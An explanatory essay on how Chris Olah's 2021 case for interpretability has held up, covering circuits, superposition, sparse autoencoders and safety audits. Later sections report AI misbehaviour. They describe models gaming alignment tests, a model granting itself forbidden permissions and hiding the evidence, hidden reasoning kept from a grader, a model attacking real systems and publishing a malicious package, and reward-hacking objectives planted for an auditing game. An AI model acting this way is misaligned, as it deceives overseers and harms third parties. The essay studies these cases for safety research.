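# Chris Olah's 2021 case for optimism about interpretability, and how it has held up

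## What Olah argued in 2021

Developers train a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs are good, rather than writing the program line by line. They end up with a working system but very little idea how it works. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs by studying those numbers and the network's internal activity.

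By 2021 Chris Olah had worked on interpretability for about seven years, first at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he led the interpretability team until December 2020. He left to help start Anthropic, a company that trains large AI models and studies their safety.

Olah gave the fullest statement of his views from that time in a long conversation with Rob Wiblin, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, which came out in August 2021 as episode 107 of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The episode combines several recording sessions. In one of them, Wiblin describes an article from March 2021 as a couple of weeks old, so some of the views date from that spring. Episode 108, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, followed a week later and covers Olah's career.

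Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave an earlier, secondhand account of Olah's views in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, posted on 1 November 2019. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks.) Hubinger wrote the post after much discussion with Olah, but he warns at the start that it gives his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs, "not necessarily what he actually believes". Olah thanked him in the comments, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show that he agreed with all of it. The post explains parts of the argument that the interview only touches on, and those parts are slightly weaker evidence of what Olah thought.

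### Reading an algorithm off the weights

Most of Olah's evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that takes a photograph and returns a category, such as a breed of dog. It does this through layers of neurons. Each neuron is a small calculation that takes the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight (or parameter), a number set during training, and adds up the results. One neuron excites another if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

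A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Olah usually used the word for whatever makes a single neuron fire, such as a curve, a line or a change of colour. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, and it computes later features from earlier ones.

The circuit he described at most length in the interview detects dogs' heads, and no engineer designed it. InceptionV1 has two pathways for this, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, each pathway builds a better detector for its own direction and inhibits the other pathway, in effect applying a rule that a dog's head can face only one way. At the end, another neuron takes input from both pathways and fires for either direction. *Zoom In*, the March 2020 article that introduced this style of research, lists the features involved as eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

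To read a circuit like this, researchers must first find out what its neurons respond to. Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, illustrate this with code in which each variable has a name, such as "is_line" or "is_car", but only question marks for a definition. One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that make it fire. Another is feature visualization, which starts with random noise and changes the image little by little until the neuron fires strongly. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire, so this method separates causes from things that merely tend to appear alongside them. Neither method gives a single answer for a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. Olah told Wiblin that nobody knew why such neurons exist.

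He also reported that the same features, and even the same circuits, form in networks with different designs and different training images. A network trained on pictures of buildings and scenes, without cats or dogs, still had many of the same early features. If circuits recur across networks, researchers do not have to start from nothing each time. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who summarised the research in his Alignment Newsletter, thought the claim that features and circuits recur was the most speculative of the group's main claims, with mostly anecdotal support.

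### What counted as understanding

Olah's standard for understanding part of a network was being able to rebuild it by hand. A researcher would start with a network whose weights were all zero, write in the weights, and check that the result did what the original part did. The researcher would then swap the handmade part into the original network.

The group did this for a family of ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata et al., 2021) traced how the network builds them. Simple stripe detectors feed rough line detectors, which feed proper line detectors and early curve detectors. Those two then combine into the final curve detectors. Olah then made an artificial version of the neurons. According to Shah, he chose the weights without looking at the original ones. The artificial neurons came close to the originals on synthetic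 curves of many radii and orientations.

This is unusually good evidence that the explanation is right, since a vague or mistaken account of the circuit would not have produced working curve detectors. Shah notes, however, that the handmade version, unlike the original, was not robust to colours and textures. The curve neurons were also a favourable case because, according to *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the series, they have no meaningful secondary function. The known set of curve detectors was also incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports others that do not show up when neurons are examined one at a time.

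Olah set the bar so high partly because of sceptics. A colleague he respected had once told him that all interpretability research was bullshit. People within the field also disagreed about what an explanation was for. Some wanted a numerical score for interpretability, and others wanted user studies of whether explanations helped people. Olah wanted falsifiable statements about mechanism. He compared small circuits to the axioms of mathematics, which working mathematicians rarely mention even though their results can in principle be reduced to them.

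Hubinger described the ambition as even larger, a kind of reverse compilation that turns a whole network into code people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network, whereas most other methods only approximate what a network does in particular cases.

Olah wanted this mainly for safety. Tests of a system's behaviour cover only the situations someone thought to test, and he worried about the rest. He also hoped people might learn about the world by studying what a model had learned, an idea he called microscope AI.

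### Five ways to reach large models

Olah told 80,000 Hours that the main downside of the approach was scale. The largest circuit he and his colleagues had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He offered five ways to overcome this problem.

One was that the parts of large networks may be easier to understand than the parts of small ones. A weak model lacks the capacity to represent the right concepts, so it uses muddled ones that combine several things. As models improve, the concepts get crisper. For example, Hubinger says that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He also describes a curve that Olah liked to draw, in which interpretability starts high for very simple models, falls as models become more complicated, rises as their concepts sharpen, and falls again somewhere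 past human-level performance, where the concepts may be crisp but alien to people.

Olah had little evidence for this. The most rigorous result he could cite was a paper by Jacob Hilton in which features became more interpretable as the training data became more diverse, but more diverse data is not the same as a larger or stronger model. He also raised the main counterargument, that a larger model has more neurons but also more things worth representing, so the crowding that makes small models hard to interpret might never go away.

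His next suggestion had more behind it. A motif is a pattern of connections that recurs in many circuits, so that understanding it once explains many parts; Olah took the idea from systems biology. The last step of the dog-head circuit is a simple motif, the union of two cases. The motif that saved the most work was equivariance, in which a network contains many transformed copies of one feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, start from the standard mathematical definition:

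f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve detectors, x is an image, f(x) lists how strongly each of the ten detectors fires at some point in the image, and g is a rotation about that point. Rotating the image and then computing the list gives roughly the same result as computing the list first and then shifting each number to the detector for the new orientation. The weights have the same symmetry. Someone who understands one curve detector therefore understands the other nine. Many of the neurons that feed them also come in rotated families, so in total the symmetry reduced the amount to understand in the curve circuit about 50-fold.

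Olah and colleagues admit that the shortcut has drawbacks. Somebody has to find the families, which can mean studying neurons for a long time, and the copies may differ in small ways that a single explanation would miss. A worse problem for the scaling argument is that rotation applies to images and has no obvious equivalent in sentences. Shah wondered at the time whether equivariance was common to most networks or specific to vision.

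Olah's third proposal was to look for larger structures. He had seen clusters of neurons that do similar things, and regions where all the weights follow a systematic pattern, which reminded him of tissue in an animal's body. A doctor who knows that the problem is in the heart doesn't need to examine the foot. Similarly, an auditor worried about manipulation might find the region of a model that handles social reasoning and examine only that in detail. This would save far more work than any motif, because most of the network would need no close study. But it depends on a map of the model that didn't yet exist, and the auditor would have to trust that map when deciding what to ignore. Olah's answer was that work on small circuits would provide the basis for that trust.

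The remaining two proposals concern who does the work. Very few people were studying circuits in 2021, and Olah said it did not seem "entirely crazy" to put 1,000 people on systematic audits if networks came to matter enough. Wiblin suggested 10,000 or 100,000. The other proposal was to have AI systems do the analysis, which Olah called "not my favorite option". His reluctance was partly aesthetic, since he liked the idea of humans understanding things, and partly practical, since the proposals he had heard combined immature ideas from AI alignment with immature ideas about circuits, which multiplied the ways to fail. He conceded that automation was a good fallback.

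### The arithmetic

GPT-3, the best-known large language model of the time, has 175 billion parameters. That is 3.5 million pieces of 50,000 parameters each, or 3,500 pieces for each of Olah's 1,000 auditors. An auditor who finished one piece every working day would need about 14 years. By comparison, several researchers had written a series of long articles on the curve circuit.

The figure of 3,500 pieces per auditor already includes the 50-fold saving, so dividing by 50 again to get 70 would count the saving twice. Olah and Shah both apply the factor of 50 to the curve circuit itself. The circuit has 50,000 parameters before the simplification, and people could get through it because the symmetry left them with about 1,000 parameters' worth of distinct structure. The figure of 3,500 therefore assumes that every part of a language model is as repetitive as the curve detectors. If a language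 model had no such symmetry, a manageable piece would be nearer 1,000 parameters, and each auditor would face 175,000 pieces.

This calculation is crude because circuits overlap, and understanding each piece separately is not the same as understanding the whole. Still, it suggests that motifs and extra staff together could not have closed the gap, and that the case for optimism rested mostly on crisper features, larger structures, or automation, the option Olah liked least. He seems to have recognized some of this, since he told Wiblin that simply scaling up the existing circuits method was not what he would bet on most.

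### Neuroscience, and how confident he was

Wiblin also raised the concern that neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades and still cannot explain it in anything like the detail that a safety case for an AI system would need. Olah agreed that this was a real concern, and that neuroscience had orders of magnitude more researchers than his own research area. But he replied that artificial networks are much easier to study, for reasons he had set out in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021).

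A researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network, on as many inputs as they like, without noise. They can also read the network's connections and their exact strengths, whereas neuroscientists are still struggling to map which neurons connect to which. Researchers can edit a network, generate inputs that activate a chosen neuron, and all study identical copies. A network like InceptionV1 also applies the same neuron at every position in an image, which can cut the number of distinct neurons in its early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. Olah puts the first visual area of the human brain at about 150 million neurons, compared with roughly 1,000 in all of InceptionV1's early vision.

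These are large advantages, and they explain why slow progress on the brain need not mean slow progress on networks. They help less with scale, because even with complete access, no team can look at the neurons of a large language model one at a time, as a small team can with 1,000 neurons.

Olah said he was relatively optimistic, maybe "greater than 50% optimistic". He added that he was the person who ought to be the most hopeful, and was "probably slightly delusionally optimistic about it". He called scaling "probably the thing that I'm most scared of". He wanted other people to pursue other safety agendas in case his failed. He gave no date or definition of success, so the number reflects his state of mind and can't be scored as a forecast.

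Olah had switched to language models very recently and called himself an amateur in the area. He and his colleagues had reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits related to meta-learning (roughly, learning how to learn). This had seemed quite easy, and he saw no fundamental reason why the approach should fail on language models.

Some of what he said, or what his argument needed, is definite enough to check against later evidence:

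- Features get easier to interpret as models get stronger, at least up to about human level.
- Motifs simplify circuits by large factors in language models as well as in vision.
- Networks have large-scale structure that shows an auditor where to look.
- Circuit analysis works on language models.
- Humans can do most of the analysis, with automation in reserve.
- Inspecting a model's internals catches problems that tests of its behaviour miss.
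- People can learn new things about the world from what a model has learned.

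## Whether the method scaled to large language models

The circuits method starts from individual neurons, so it works best when each neuron responds to one recognisable feature. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The best-known example in InceptionV1 fired both for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Olah told 80,000 Hours that such neurons slowed the work down and made him less sure that he had understood everything. A feature might be present very faintly in every neuron, "hiding between the neurons", and someone checking them one at a time would miss it.

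As a possible remedy, he asked whether researchers could "unfold a neural network into a larger neural network" that has no polysemantic neurons. Much of the interpretability work on large language models between 2023 and 2025 attempted this. It produced millions of readable features and some convincing circuits, but nothing close to a reverse-engineered model. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, Olah's co-author on the early circuits work, argued that unfolding had never been necessary.

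### Three features in two neurons

By February 2023, when he gave the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah took superposition seriously as an explanation. This is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Their joint activity is a point on a plane, and a feature can be any arrow on that plane. To store three features, set the arrows 120 degrees apart:

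d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the neurons' activity is x = (1, 0). Each feature's strength can be read back by multiplying its arrow by x, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. This gives 1 for feature 1 and −½ for each of the others. Many artificial neurons replace negative results with zero, and doing the same here makes the readings exactly right.

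Features are misread when they occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present, x = (½, √3/2), and each reads as ½ instead of 1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and each reads as 0. The arrangement therefore suits sparse features, meaning ones that are rarely present. If each feature independently appears on one input in 100, two or more occur together on only about three inputs in 10,000.

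Someone who looked only at the first neuron would see its activity rise for feature 1 and fall for features 2 and 3, and would call the neuron polysemantic.

In the talk, Olah reported that small artificial networks use superposition when their features are sparse enough, fitting as many as five features into two dimensions. He described the result as a larger, sparser network folded on top of itself. He said the evidence from large models was only suggestive, though superposition seemed much more common in language models than in vision models.

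Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition is happening. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, two neurons represent two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

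### Unfolding with a sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the arrows. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. For an activation x it computes a strength fᵢ(x), zero or more, for each feature on the list, and then rebuilds x as

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant offset and each arrow dᵢ has length 1. Training adjusts the arrows and the strengths to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

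L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second is the total strength of the features used, and λ sets how much accuracy is lost in order to use fewer features.

The toy example also shows a weakness. The point (½, √3/2) is feature 1 plus feature 2, which adds 2λ to the second term. But the point is one unit from the origin, so a fourth arrow pointing at it would add only λ. If the two features appear together often enough, training can produce a new "1 and 2" feature that the model itself never uses. The list of features therefore depends partly on the loss function and may not match the model's own concepts.

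*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) decomposed the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers set that feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

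This was good evidence that large language models contain readable features, which was still in doubt in 2021. The result was also plainly incomplete. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They thought finding every feature could take far more computing power than it took to train Sonnet.

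### From features to circuits

In 2021 Olah reported early success with circuits in language models, very likely meaning induction heads, which he described in the 2023 talk. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier words to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. Olah said that these heads form in every model he had seen with enough layers, and that a visible bump appears in the training curve when they do.

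Early analysis of copying heads was indirect because, as Olah recalled in a July 2025 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, "we had no way to extract features from superposition". He and his colleagues instead looked for a mathematical signature of copying in the products of weight matrices. With features available, he could describe a copying head directly, as one that turns the feature for X into a feature that makes the model say X.

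Two Anthropic papers of March 2025 went further, tracing circuits through Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a cross-layer transcoder, whose 30 million features stand in for the model's ordinary neurons. Swapping them in gives a "replacement model". For one prompt at a time, the researchers:

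- ran the original model and recorded where its attention heads looked and how far the replacement's calculations were off
- held the attention fixed and added the errors back, so that the replacement gave the same output as the original
- calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and removed the minor contributions
- tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

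Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas, which promoted the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The experiment confirmed that Haiku, a commercial model, used the state as an intermediate step in its reasoning.

The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the diagrams are incomplete. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't show why an attention head attended where it did. The error terms added to the diagrams represent unexplained computation, and the diagrams mostly omit features whose inactivity matters. Each diagram also covers only one prompt and could take hours to read. The evidence about Dallas is weaker than the evidence for curve detectors, where Olah had written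 the weights by hand and put them into the network, but it comes from a vastly larger model.

Feature labels can mislead too. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner compared two features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect, because it dealt with the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. They then built ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.446 using the standard descriptions, and 0.355 when it was also told which later features each one feeds. The groups were chosen to be hard, but researchers normally rely on the standard descriptions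 to say what a feature means.

### Olah's later assessments

Olah remained hopeful, but he changed his mind about what made the problem hard. In the 2023 talk he compared reverse-engineering a network to reverse-engineering the Linux kernel without knowing anything about it, and suggested the task might be "merely very hard but not impossible". He said that the usefulness of the work would "rise or fall" on superposition, and that until researchers understood it, unknown behaviours could always appear suddenly.

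*Interpretability Dreams*, an essay he published that May, describes how solving superposition would provide the secure foundation he had wanted in 2021. Researchers could then build on that foundation to explain larger structures.

By July 2024, superposition was no longer the only main question. Olah's note *The Next Five Hurdles* listed features that the autoencoders miss, features spread across several layers, and superposition among attention heads. The fourth hurdle was interference weights, which are connections that exist only because directions overlap, like the stray −½ readings in the toy example. The fifth was "zooming out", or getting from a huge number of small circuits to a picture of the whole model. The 2021 proposal to look for larger structure had the same aim, but little of that work had been done.

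A companion note, *The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?*, considers the first hurdle. Autoencoders find common features most easily, and rare features may be far more numerous but impractical to extract. The title compares them to the matter that astronomers infer but cannot see. This matters for safety because the behaviour an auditor most wants to find may well be rare. It also revives Olah's 2021 worry about what was hidden between the neurons, since something could now be hidden between the features.

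### Are better models easier to read?

Olah also hoped that models would become more readable as they improved. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) includes a curve on which readability rises until about human level, then falls as the models' concepts become alien. Hubinger thought this decline might disappear if AI helped people read the models. Olah told 80,000 Hours that even if the decline remained, understanding systems at or somewhat above human level would be "a pretty big safety win".

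Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested the rising part of the curve in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in a network, then asked them to pick which of two new images would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 responses covering 767 units in nine models, and found no benefit to interpretability from larger models or larger training sets. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1.

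That is fairly strong evidence against a general upward trend in vision models. It does not settle whether the same is true of circuits, because guessing which image excites a unit is a much weaker kind of understanding than knowing how the network computes the unit's activation. The experiment also tested units individually, so any features spread over several units would have lowered a model's score.

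### Cammarata's case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, an AI company that does interpretability research, reaches a much more optimistic view after re-examining the same network. He and Olah had found the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the example was "the only one I ever saw".

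He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

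If this holds up, Olah was right in 2021 to start from neurons, but the rising curve needs a different explanation, because architecture made the difference and size hardly mattered. The result seems to conflict with the human experiment, in which newer architectures did no better than the original. They may disagree partly because they used different measures. Cammarata's most dramatic comparison concerns one layer, which he judged after many months of studying neurons, whereas the participants in the experiment had a handful of images.

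His main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An earlier project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

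Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new triggers during training, each growing out of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These triggers look arbitrary at the end of training, but each step makes sense when seen in order. Superposition can put two things on the same neuron simply because they rarely interfere, so the pairing carries almost no information. When the pairing comes from recursive generalization, a researcher can trace how it arose.

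He calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on the thresholds chosen, including how weak an activation must be to be ignored. The explanation is also risky because almost any two things are related somehow, so an investigator who expects a connection will tend to find one. Watching neurons during training helps guard against this by showing whether the intermediate steps appear.

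### The replies

Some researchers were unimpressed by the essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford said it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Hilton is hardly hostile to optimism about interpretability, since Olah cited his work in support of it in 2021.

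Goodfire's more technical case followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one that clearly dominated, though the researchers accept that some are polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that made it fire from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison. In a harder simulation test, predicting a neuron's strong activations word by word reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

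Support also came from Anthropic, where much of the work on sparse autoencoders had taken place. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions, so the figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's.

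These results don't fully resolve Olah's old worry. A 2.9% rise in average loss is small, but a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts would barely affect the average. Tigges and colleagues also set weak activations to zero, and a faint, widely spread feature would be found in those activations.

The most direct test of scale so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), from a new research group. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% allowance. In all four families of dense models (the ordinary kind, without experts), larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

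| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to large models because they start with a lower loss, which makes 2.9% of it a smaller absolute allowance. But a twentyfold increase in Gemma 3 is still hard to dismiss, and it bears directly on Olah's scaling problem. Even if every neuron in a large model were perfectly clear, an auditor would still have far more of them to follow for every word. The group has not yet checked whether 90% of neuron poles really have one main job, but says it will study that next.

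## What interpretability has done for safety

An auditor may not need to follow every neuron in a model to make it safer. In 2021 Olah described to 80,000 Hours a range of outcomes, each less ambitious than the one before:

- People completely understand a very powerful AI system and can be confident that nothing unsafe is going on inside it. In an even better version they also learn from it, which is microscope AI.
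- They understand one slice of the system, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it is manipulating them.
- They catch some problems with some probability, and when they do, they get to start again. Olah called this a mulligan, golf's word for a replayed shot.
- They can't count on catching problems in the final system, but the problems they find in earlier ones help society judge how common such problems are.

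He admitted that nobody yet had a compelling case of interpretability improving a system.

The lower outcomes are worth more than they sound. Suppose a share q of newly trained models has a dangerous flaw, and an audit finds the flaw with probability p and never raises a false alarm. If developers discard every model that fails the audit and train another, the share of released models with the flaw is

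q(1 − p) / (1 − qp)

With q at 10% and p at 50%, this comes to about 5.3%, so even a mediocre audit nearly halves the risk. The formula assumes that each new model is an independent draw. Developers who keep adjusting the training until a model passes the audit may end up with a flaw that the audit can't detect. Olah's last outcome also depends on p. Auditors who find flaws in 5% of models can infer that 10% have them only if they know that they miss half.

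### Understanding one slice

Nobody has completely understood any large language model, so the first outcome remains a hope. There are partial examples of the second.

One concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recounts how its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, which researchers make by running a model on two contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other:

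v = x(test) − x(not a test)

They then subtract some multiple of v from the model's activations while it runs, which weakens whatever distinguishes the two prompts. Sonnet misbehaved about 8% of the time with the vector subtracted.

This is close to what Olah wanted interpretability for. A behavioural test had stopped working, and researchers partly repaired it using their access to the model's internals. They did not repair the model itself. The 8% also warrants some caution because, as Google DeepMind points out, it is hard to verify that an intervention like this has removed the awareness of being tested without causing misbehaviour as a side effect.

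An example closer to Olah's own comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Researchers caught the model adding code to a file to give itself permission for an edit it was not supposed to make, then removing the evidence. The model described the removal as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that internal representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active. An activation verbalizer, which translates activations into ordinary language, labelled the removal "cleanup to avoid detection".

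In that case the researchers could already see what the model had done, and its internals gave them evidence about why. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) mentions a training episode in which the written record would have been less help, because the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the grader but left that reasoning out of the scratchpad where it writes out its work. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved". There is little basis for crediting interpretability with the improvement, since developers change many things between versions.

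These examples still fall short of Olah's second outcome. An active concealment feature is a reason to worry, but its inactivity is reassuring only if auditors know how often a model conceals things without activating it.

### The auditing game

An auditing game tests how much auditors miss. One team plants a flaw in a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The idea appears in the 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The game's great advantage is that the first team knows the right answer, which is rarely known in interpretability research.

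Marks and colleagues ran a version at Anthropic, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the hidden aim of doing whatever reward models (the automated graders that developers use in training) rate highly, even when users would not want it. They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired the general aim and not just the specific exploits it was trained on.

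Four teams investigated a model with a hidden aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the aim, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attempts to prompt the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not discover the aim.

This is evidence that access to more than a model's behaviour helps an auditor. It is weaker evidence that interpretability in particular helps, because the three successful teams also had the training data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is suitably modest about the result in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writing that some of the teams "productively applied interpretability tools" and that the methods still need to scale. Four teams and one planted flaw are also far too few to estimate p, and teams in an exercise like this have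 good reason to expect a flaw.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic had to investigate flaws that nobody had planted. It disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

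Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Interpretability should help answer questions like what the model actually believed about its situation.

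Most of the answer came from another method, in which the investigators reran the model from chosen points in the record and edited the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, although it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Analyses of its activations "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. Similar analyses gave weak evidence that a second model, an internal research system, had rationalised what it saw to continue with the task. The interpretability work supported the conclusion, which would probably have been much the same without it.

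Interpretability did not provide an early warning either. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no sign of misalignment this severe. The whole audit failed here, not just interpretability, and nobody had tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. But Olah had hoped that looking inside a model would cover situations nobody had foreseen.

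The investigation also gives a good reason to keep working on interpretability. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the model's own account can repeat the model's mistakes, though monitors that block actions as they happen did catch this kind of behaviour.

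Olah's last outcome, helping society judge how common problems are, has so far depended mostly on watching behaviour, and none of the figures below required anyone to read a network's weights. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) has as its headline figure that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In a simulated exercise based on the earlier incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer Claude models. Anthropic also scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which turned up the four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

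### Whether simpler methods are enough

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through a long list of ways in which interpretability might make AI safer and found nearly all of them unconvincing. He thought that using it to audit models for deception was out of reach, and that more new researchers should work on other approaches. A sceptic in the discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* called current work "very far from being useful", but thought that a young field could become useful as its methods grew more powerful.

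Results since 2023 answer part of Segerie's case. The Sonnet 4.5 audit was a practical use of interpretability, and interpretability helped at least some of the teams in the auditing game. His objection about deception still has force, because the evidence from Mythos 5 was weak even when investigators knew which transcript to examine.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team put a related worry to an experimental test, which it described in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe does this by giving each activation a learned weight and adding up:

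score = w · x + c

A request with a high score counts as harmful. The team compared this method with probes that used a few features from a sparse autoencoder. It expected the sparse autoencoder probes to do better on requests unlike the training data, because a classifier built from meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

Instead, the ordinary probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests, while probes that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. As a result, the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

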